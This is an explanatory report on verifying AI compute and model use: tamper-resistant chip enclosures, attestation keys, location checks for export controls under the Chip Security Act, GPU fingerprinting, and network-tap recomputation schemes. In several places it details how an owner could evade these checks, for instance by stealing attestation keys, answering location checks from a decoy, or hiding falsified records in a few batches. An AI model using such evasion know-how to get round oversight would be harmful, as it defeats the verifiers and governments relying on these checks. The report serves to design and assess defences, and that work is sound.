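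None of these protections identifies the model a chip is running. With a valid licence, the chip will run either model M or model N. Petrie mentions two possibilities for future work: licences for particular weights, and blocks that attest to the computations they have allowed. But to attest, a block would need its own secret, which would again give the owner something to steal.

### Is there room for glitch protection?

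Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI through hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari doubts that Petrie's blocks have enough room for their defences. Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors per block. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which leaves about 4,000 for everything else. Ansari says the block would also need glitch detectors and protection against leaking secrets through its power use, and that smartcards and payment terminals devote considerable space to such defences.

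The worry about leaks matters less for Petrie's main design, because its blocks hold no secrets. The worry about glitch detectors is more serious, but Petrie could make the blocks larger. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, so doubling their size would bring that to 1%. Nobody has built the blocks, so it is uncertain whether detectors that small would work well.

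### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari argues that it makes little sense to call a chip tamper-proof without saying who might tamper with it, and describes three tiers:

| Tier | Attacker | Likely methods | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware and disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than complying |
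| 2 | Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries | Glitching, and measuring power use to extract secrets | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| 3 | States with specialised chip laboratories | Editing circuits, probing chips and sabotaging the supply chain | Ensure that an attack leaves evidence |

The line between the first two tiers may be in the wrong place. Researchers glitched AMD's server processors with equipment that cost about $42, so a company could easily afford to try the same attack.

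Ansari's model for states is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with inspections and remote surveillance. A state can still divert material, but it risks being caught. By analogy, an AI chip would not have to be tamper-proof if tampering left evidence that an inspector could find later.

Ansari adds that physical attacks do not scale even for states, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. That is probably true of editing circuits, but other physical attacks are much faster. Glitching a Tegra X2 took seconds once researchers had developed the attack, and extracting a key with TEE.fail reportedly took about 15 minutes.

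A second paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), applies the tiers to models in use and also considers the attacker's role, such as a deployer that lies about which model it is running. It rates 20 further mechanisms, 15 of which build on technology already in commercial production, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer. A state that had promised to run M but wanted to run N would be this kind of attacker.

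### What an inspector would find

Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone looks at the right chip. In Shavit's example, inspectors examine 63 of an owner's 100,000 chips each month. If the owner has opened the enclosures of all 3,800 chips in the illegal training run, and inspectors recognise any tampering they see, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.038)^63 = 91%

If the owner has opened only one chip's enclosure and copied its signing key, the chance that the sample includes that chip is 0.06%. Even a sample of 10,000 chips would include it only 10% of the time. The comparison with nuclear material is weakest here, because plutonium cannot be copied, whereas one copied key can sign any number of reports.

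The owner could also take the key from a chip that inspectors will never see. Petrie and Aarne note that a company might plausibly report a few tampered devices as lost. All the remaining chips would then pass inspection.

Petrie and Aarne write that tamper-evident enclosures are enough for verification, because tampering with a large number of devices could not go undetected. That is reasonable only if cheating requires tampering with many devices. A register that exposed repeated use of one key could ensure that it does, provided the verifier also cancelled the key of any chip that was lost, broken or overdue for inspection. To hide the illegal run, the owner would then need thousands of keys from chips that inspectors could still choose to inspect.

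The inspectors would also need reliable seals. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals could apparently be broken. If inspectors recognised only half of the opened enclosures, their chance of catching the illegal run would fall from 91% to 70%.

A tamper-responsive enclosure protects against theft more directly, because it erases the key before an intruder can copy it. It does this without an inspector, but it needs a battery to run its sensors when the owner cuts the power. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors would know to investigate if the signal stopped.

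Another option they discuss is to generate the key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall. Damaging the wall would change those properties, and therefore the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key might take seconds, so the enclosure would also need sensors to respond to some attacks in time.

Erasing a key helps only if it happens before an attacker can read the key. A state could practise on spare chips until it found a way past the sensors, as it could with glitch detectors, so inspectors would still need to examine some enclosures that had never raised an alarm.

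### What exists so far

According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or the embedded off-switches, or tested them against physical attacks. No red-team test of a complete system appears to have been published since. Petrie and Aarne mention one FlexHEG prototype, which takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use that can help identify the type of work the chip is doing.

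One researcher has tested a more drastic response to tampering: physically destroying the chip. The abstract of *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, an August 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, describes eight tests using the Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU. Four destroyed the chip, one only dislodged it, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. The tests did not cover the sensors that would have to detect an intruder first. Safety rules would also make such a device difficult to install in ordinary data centres. The project's supporters included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder.

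Larger programmes are still proposals. Petrie and Aarne outline a project costing between $10 million and $100 million. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress, calls for about $30 million over three years to fund a mature prototype, which chip companies would then have to turn into a product.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of data-centre construction. They estimated that new chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer started work. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing servers might take two to four years if the parts were easy to integrate. Seals and cameras that made existing servers tamper-evident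 could be ready in one to three years.

AI companies may pay for some of this work themselves, because they want to stop spies from stealing their models. The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for tamper protection around an AI chip's computing cores and memory. It advises companies to involve chipmakers early, since such features take years to develop. But a company that buys a sealed chip to protect its own model will probably want to be able to open it for repairs and install new keys afterwards. A verifier could not allow that without an inspector present.

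## The Chip Security Act and location checks that use the same keys

Tamper-responsive enclosures and off-switches for AI chips are still designs, but US lawmakers are close to requiring something simpler. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some method to find out whether the chips have gone to a forbidden country. This is the closest chip attestation has come to a legal mandate. The bill concerns only where a chip is, so a chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia would comply whether it had M or N in its memory.

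The bill responds to smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, has to rely on trade records, intelligence, tips and occasional checks abroad.

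### What the bill requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate bill covers high-performance AI chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

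*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year, instead of the original bill's 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable".

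The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site also qualify. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, so it could carry out the law without requiring chips to sign anything. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knows the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

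The Chip Security Act became part of the annual defence authorisation bill in December 2026. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills included in the defence bill.

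The act was not yet law on 9 December because both chambers still had to vote. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, had predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Congress would probably pass all three bills by the end of the year. He also told Reuters that the package softened one of the other two bills, so the tracking rules may differ from the March version as well.

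### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia told him otherwise in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, the company's representatives said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

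Foster wants the bill to pass and his is the only account of those meetings, but it is plausible because the most important part of the technology already exists. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that someone had already demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary servers rented from Google. James Petrie, a compute security expert, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the necessary key is already inside the processors.

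The association and Foster may also mean different things by "feasible". It is fairly easy to make a chip answer a location check when its owner is honest, but securing the check against an owner who can physically attack the chip is the same unsolved problem as protecting any other attestation key.

### Distance from delay

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares ways to locate a chip. GPS is precise, but someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment, and the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Methods that rely on nearby phone masts or wifi routers are also easy to manipulate. IAPS therefore prefers measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

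A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs it with its attestation key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × (total delay − signing time) / 2

The division by two is there because the message travels both ways.

Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, receives the chip's signed reply after 10 milliseconds. If the chip needs 2 milliseconds to sign, the signals spent 8 milliseconds travelling, or 4 each way. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is at most 800 kilometres from Singapore. It cannot be in Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A cautious verifier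 might instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 1,200 kilometres and still rule out Hainan.

A slow reply is much less informative. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the first calculation would put the chip up to 2,800 kilometres away, a range that includes part of southern China, but the chip could also be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. An owner can always add delay but can't remove the delay that distance causes, so the test can confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't prove that it isn't.

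The method also works badly near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule China out only if the reply's travel time were no more than 1.5 milliseconds. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometres. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of the bill from a US think tank, points out that smugglers could put their chips in places where the estimate is ambiguous.

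### A decoy with the right key

Only the signature shows that the chip in question sent the reply, because the delay shows just that something near Singapore answered. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, says the difficulty is knowing whether the replies are correct. It quotes an engineer at the chip company Rambus who thinks authenticated connections can solve this. That is true as long as the key that authenticates the chip stays inside it.

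If the owner extracts the attestation key, they can ship the chip to China and leave a copy of the key on an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur. The computer signs each nonce and answers within 10 milliseconds, so the chip appears never to have moved. With enough stolen keys, one computer could answer for a whole warehouse of chips. Researchers have stolen such keys from AMD and Intel server processors, though nobody appears to have publicly reported stealing one from an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

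Relaying, which can deceive other kinds of attestation, fails here. If a smuggler's decoy forwarded each nonce to the real chip in Hainan, the round trip would add at least 19 milliseconds at fibre speed, and the landmark would detect the delay. Glitching the chip into running altered firmware would help only if that firmware could read the key and copy it off the chip, because the chip itself would still be too far from Singapore.

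A smuggler would also need a way to extract the keys that leaves the chip working and is cheap enough to repeat for every chip in the shipment. An owner who wants to forge reports about a model can destroy a few GPUs to get their keys, but a smuggler has to get the keys from GPUs they intend to sell.

| What the owner does | What the landmark sees |
|---|---|
| Moves the chip to China and disconnects it | No reply |
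| Moves the chip and lets it answer | A slow reply |
| Moves the chip and forwards each nonce to it | A slow reply |
| Moves the chip and leaves a decoy with its key | A normal reply |
| Keeps the chip in place and rents it to a Chinese company | A normal reply |
| Keeps the chip in place and runs N instead of M | A normal reply |

Chip rental is a real concern because a location check could find chips that had left a data centre, but not chips that stayed there while a Chinese customer used them. Singapore-based Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, had a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, according to McGuire. The US government tried to address such rentals in November 2026 with a separate rule against renting China large quantities of the chips it is not allowed to buy.

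### What CSET recommends

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that only response-time checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, posting chips to an inspector, inventory software and GPS did not meet the security criterion.

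The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of response-time checks and physical inspections. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. The researchers recommend response-time checks as the main method, with inspectors investigating the leads, and conclude that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial".

Estimates of that cost have risen as the designs became more specific. In 2024 IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer later reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At $30,000 per AI chip, $12.5 million would buy about 400 chips, so the servers would be a small expense compared with the trade they monitored. R Street Institute gives CSET's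 range as 39 to 500 servers.

CSET wants BIS to let companies choose their own method at first, then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. It also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. Nvidia, for example, reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

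A third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. The bill relies more on exporters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the bill, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That reassures customers who worry about surveillance, but a chipmaker would be the first to judge evidence against its own buyers.

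The R Street Institute reports that CSET considered signing the replies in software, firmware or hardware. Software is the cheapest and least secure option. Hardware is the most secure but can't be added to chips already in use, so CSET chose firmware. Secure boot therefore matters to location checks too, because it keeps an owner from replacing that firmware with a version that leaks the key. Some of the chips under export controls have no TEE to protect the key.

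R Street itself objects that a network path into the TEE would expose it to attack and so defeat its purpose. This seems too strong, because Nvidia's GPUs already sign reports that other software sends across a network. But any code added to the firmware might contain a flaw, and attackers could also flood the landmarks with traffic to stop them from working.

CSET warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings", which it believes have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost might deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many.

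### Nvidia's fleet software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America reports that the data could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

If Nvidia extends attestation to Fleet Intelligence, as its engineers have discussed, signed reports could confirm that the chips the tool displays are genuine. But those reports contain no location, so the country shown would presumably still have to come from network data or from the customer. The tool is also for owners who want to monitor their own chips, so a smuggler has no reason to install it.

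### Identifying a chip without a key

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to verify a chip's location without depending on a stored key. They propose to record how each chip behaves before sale and later check that it still behaves the same way. The method relies on the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs.

The test makes the GPU's computing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and repeating the race many times produces a long list of numbers that serves as a fingerprint. The landmark also sends a seed, a random number that determines which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so an owner cannot record one answer and keep replaying it.

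They rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the test 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the registered record and compared the other two with the records. The closest match came from the same chip in 98.8% of cases. When they ran the check twice and kept the better match, it came from the same chip in every case, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

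Picking the right chip out of 24 is easier than out of a hundred thousand, and Tee and Happel expect a larger population to need more runs per chip. They also have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use, and if it drifted, honest owners would look like smugglers.

The method's security is also unproven. It works only if nobody can simulate a chip well enough to answer in its place, and Tee and Happel say nobody can be confident of that until people have repeatedly tried and failed to break the method. They suggest developing many different tests, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones might still face a new one.

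Timing may be the hardest part. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the signals in the Kuala Lumpur example travel for 8 milliseconds. An owner who made the test run 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometres of distance in fibre. The test would have to be much shorter, or its running time extremely predictable, to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China.

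Registration would also take time. Eight runs per seed take about 23 seconds, so a chip given a new seed every week for five years would need about an hour and 40 minutes of testing before sale. The scheme protects against an owner who can open the chip, but the verifier would have to keep its database of test records secret, because anyone who stole it could look up the right answers.

### Good enough to find smugglers

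IAPS accepts that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could fool location checks, but still recommends them. It argues that the checks would deter most smugglers and help investigators decide where to look. It expects the checks, combined with a central register of chips, to make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state adversaries.

A made-up example shows why a forgeable check can still be useful. Suppose the register lists 100,000 exported chips, of which 2,000 are secretly in China. Smugglers have stolen the keys of 500 of these and left decoys, so those 500 pass the check. The other 1,500 fail or do not reply. Of the 98,000 chips that are not in China, 1% also fail because they are in storage or have a poor connection. Investigators would have 2,480 leads, and about 60% of those chips would be in China, compared with 2% if they had chosen chips at random.

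Inspectors can visit the address, ask to see the chips and trace the sale, so they do not have to prove anything from the delay alone. A visit might expose a decoy if they found one small computer instead of a room full of servers. Even if the 500 chips with stolen keys escape notice, the check has still made smuggling more expensive and less common, which is as much as export enforcement usually achieves.

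Someone who wanted proof of compliance would look at the other list, the 97,520 chips that passed. In the example, 500 of those are in China, but a verifier could not tell from the results whether the number was 500 or zero. The chips that pass falsely also belong to the owners with the best laboratories. Those owners are a minority of the smugglers an export office deals with, but under a treaty between states they may be the parties whose compliance must be verified.

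Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence verified before the chip could connect. In the example above, if failed checks were treated as leads, the owners of the 980 chips that wrongly failed would get a visit or a phone call. Under a licensing law, their chips might stop working until someone sorted out the mistake.

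## Checking the model from outside the chip

An owner has a reason to steal an attestation key because verifiers trust anything signed with it. A verifier can avoid this problem by treating the AI chip as untrusted and using no evidence from it. Instead, devices outside the chip record the data entering and leaving the servers, and other computers later rerun a random sample of the work to check whether the declared model gives the same outputs.

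Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, set out a design of this kind in a June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The design is meant for an agreement between rival states. The prover is a government working with all the country's companies, and the verifier is a rival government that wants to steal the prover's models. The system has to work with existing AI chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody appears to have built all of it.

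### From a request to a verdict

The monitored servers form a closed group, perhaps a few hundred AI chips, that can communicate with the outside world only over certain network links. Each link has a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps. While the servers are working, the following happens continuously:

1. A user's request comes in over the link and the answer goes out over it. The tap receives both as part of one stream of bytes, mixed with everything else.
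2. The tap hashes the stream piece by piece, without interpreting it.
3. The hashes leave over an optical fibre that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive identical copies. Both store them.
4. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap has sent out nothing else.
5. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of claims about what each stretch of it contained.

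The verifier therefore holds only hashes, which reveal practically nothing about the users' questions or the model. At any later time, it can demand an explanation for some of them:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed-off cluster inside the prover's data centre.
2. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the matching part of the manifest, and the settings needed to repeat the work.
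3. The cluster has at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes and the manifest.
4. Each set reruns the declared model on the request and compares the answers.
5. Each set checks the work against the agreed rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. If all the verdicts agree, both governments receive the same short result.

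Suppose an operator has promised to run only model M, but it answers a request with model N and writes "M" in the manifest. The tap has already hashed N's answer. If the verifier picks that hash, the operator has to hand over N's answer, because no other text will match. After checking M's weights against the evaluators' hash, the computers run M and get a different answer. A stolen attestation key would not help the operator, because the AI chip has not signed anything.

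If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If a rerun gives a different answer, someone has to investigate, because the prover may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the cluster, and someone has to investigate that too.

### No single chain of trust

Attestation relies on the chip's maker, so Cankaya doubts that it can work between rival states. Such states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

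Cankaya recommends giving very low priority to building a chip that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The change adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

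In the MIRI design, each side instead trusts its own computers, and a result counts only if all the computers agree. The parts that both sides have to inspect are simple, such as the splitter that duplicates the hashes. One common type of splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Rerunning a large model still requires fast AI chips, and the verifier may not trust even the ones it brings. A small, simple computer therefore sends the fast chip the request but withholds the answer that the prover claims. A sabotaged chip cannot fake a match with an answer it has never received. (FlexHEG's guarantee processor also repeats random parts of a chip's work, but inside an enclosure that the owner must not be able to open.)

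### Network taps and power sensors

Baker and colleagues include two kinds of device outside the chip among their six layers of verification. Network taps record what the servers send and receive so that the verifier can recompute some of it. Power sensors measure how much electricity the chips use, and the verifier recomputes part of the declared work to see whether it accounts for the readings.

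Power readings could reveal that chips were busier than their owner had declared. They probably could not distinguish M from N if the two models had the same size and structure, so the verifier would depend on the recomputation to tell them apart. The readings are also imprecise. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned 18-month test in which one team builds monitoring equipment and another tries to defeat it. One target is to estimate an H100's computing from its power use to within 10%. If the errors all went in the same direction, a 10% error across a 100,000-chip cluster would equal the computing of 10,000 chips, far more than the 3,800 in Shavit's illegal training run.

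Taps can go in several places. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway on the data centre's connection to the outside world, which would cover every cluster in the building. The links between AI chips carry much more data and are harder to tap. Tapping an optical link by splitting its signal weakens the signal, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists as an open question whether the weakened signal on those links would need amplifying.

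### Repeating a calculation exactly

Rerunning M is useful only if an honest rerun gives the same answer, but AI chips often seem to give different ones. In one test cited by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, the model Qwen3-235B received the same request 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different answers.

Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a calculator rounds every result to a whole number. Then (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition disappears, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU divides long sums among many small units, and the order in which it adds the pieces depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. A tiny difference in a sum can change one word of the answer, which can change everything after it.

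*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that this variation is mostly predictable. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the type of GPU, the software, the model's format, the batch size and the division of work among GPUs were held fixed. The tests covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models, using standard software with no special settings. The exceptions were some models compressed to integers, whose software let parallel units add to the same total in whatever order they finished. For one of these, Qwen3 8B, using a different routine removed the problem.

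Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU, so a verifier doesn't need to own the same GPU. It matched individual blocks of Qwen3 4B exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, across tens of millions of intermediate values. It also matched the whole model exactly on the A100 with short inputs. It worked equally well with an H100 in confidential mode. It failed to match only on H100s with very short inputs. With 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one step differed because Nvidia's software used a proprietary routine that the program did not cover.

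A prover who records those conditions, along with the random seed and other settings that the software uses to choose words, therefore has few excuses for a mismatch. Exact recomputation can also reveal requests that the prover left out of its records, because those requests would have made the batch larger, which usually changes the rounding. With prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, however, batch size no longer affected the rounding during the stage when the model reads the prompt.

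In these experiments, the results depended on the number of other requests in a batch but not on their content. In some software, the content also matters. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which tested models that turn text into lists of numbers, found an 8-bit format in which results shifted by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. To check a system like that, the verifier would need the whole batch.

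### Accepting small differences

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a method for cases where the verifier can't reproduce the rounding. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the random seed can generate the same noise, so it should nearly always pick the same token. When it doesn't, it measures the gap:

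gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the prover's token

Say the verifier's totals are 5.20 for "cat" and 5.19 for "dog". If the prover's answer has "dog", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the answer has "tree", with a total of 2.00, the gap is 3.20 and something is wrong. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest machines produce.

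Karvonen and colleagues tested three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B), with about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. More than 98% of the tokens from honest machines matched exactly. The researchers then made small changes to the set-up and measured how well the method detected them while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest samples.

| Change to the model or settings | The two 8B models | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest machines of different types |
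|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| The model's working memory compressed to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Reliably detected |
| Slightly more randomness (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | At most a few thousand tokens | Not reliably detected |

When the verifier used the same type of GPU and software as the prover, the method detected all four changes in all three models, but none of the changes substituted a different model. An unrelated N should be much easier to detect than a compressed M, but a version of M with a little extra training might produce the same token as M most of the time. Exact recomputation would suit that case better.

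A second version of the method compares a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But an operator who wants to run N could use N to write the answer, run M over the finished text, and submit M's genuine internal record. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such records show only that M could have processed the text, not that M wrote it. The verifier would also have to check the choice of tokens.

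Cryptography might eventually make the sealed-off cluster unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover can show that M produced an answer without revealing M's weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. Cankaya assumes one proof for the whole text and estimates about 13 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, 100 GPUs could check about 11,000 answers a day, but nobody has yet reproduced a GPU's exact rounding inside such a proof.

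### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction f of the prover's records is false, and every check is decisive, so that false records always fail and honest ones always pass. As with Shavit's chip inspections, the chance that n random checks catch at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one. The verifier needs no more checks for a billion records than for a million.

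This means recomputation takes little compute. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks a day, each on about 6,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, would have a 96% chance of catching a prover who falsified 0.1% of its records. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three high-end server CPUs, and imitating the GPU's rounding would raise that to 30 or more.

The 3,200 checks in this estimate come from 50 batches of 64 requests each. A prover who knew this could put all its false records in a few batches. The verifier would then effectively be making 50 checks, and the chance of catching the prover would fall to about 5%. Picking each request from a different batch would prevent this.

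Sampling is also better at catching large violations than small ones. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. An operator who used N for only 100,000 of those would be falsifying about 0.0006% of its records. With 300 checks a day, the verifier would have slightly less than an even chance of catching a false record within a year.

False alarms weaken the method much more. Suppose 1% of honest records also fail, perhaps because of faulty hardware or a mistake in the recorded settings. In 300 checks, an honest prover will have about three failures on average, and a prover who falsifies 1% of its records will have about six. If the verifier wants no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest prover, it has to ignore anything below seven failures. It will then catch the cheat only about 39% of the time, instead of 95%. More checks help, but the number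 rises quickly:

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed if there are no false alarms | Checks needed if 1% of honest records fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | About 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | About 115,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | About 11 million |

Both columns give the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection, and the last column also limits the chance of accusing an honest prover to 5%. When false records are much rarer than false alarms, a tenfold drop in the rate of false records multiplies the number of checks needed by about 100. Exact recomputation is therefore worth some extra effort, even when allowing a tolerance would be more convenient.

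### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

Like Shavit, Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, who will cheat only if it can avoid being caught. Cheating doesn't pay for such an adversary if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a government would lose five times as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating, a detection chance of just over 20% is enough to deter it. A covert attacker loses the first time it is detected, so it can't keep trying until something works, as an open attacker can. The verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks instead of relying on a perfect one.

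This argument has limits. Cankaya concedes that a state can practise on replicas of the equipment and attack the real system only once its method is reliable. Deterrence also depends on exposure having consequences, and a government might escape them if it could plausibly blame a mismatch on faulty equipment.

### Objections to the design

Commenters on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post, raised several objections to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

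One commenter expected exact recomputation to be extremely expensive because every component has to behave predictably, including vendors' closed software, and any update might break the match unnoticed. Honest and dishonest users alike would then have a reason to move their work to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that identical results under fixed conditions are already normal when running finished models, and that the software for DeepSeek's V4 model gives the same results whatever the batch size. The commenter accepted this for finished models.

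Both agreed that training is harder to check. Some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, though predictable alternatives exist, and Cankaya did not test training. The commenter added that each training step depends on the ones before it, so even checking a sample would take a lot of computation. Shavit's proposal partly avoids this problem by saving snapshots of the weights, but it relies on the chip's own firmware to take them. Cankaya suggested starting with finished models and, until better methods are ready, auditing new models after they are trained. This design would therefore help much less in enforcing a limit on training than in enforcing a rule about which model may answer users.

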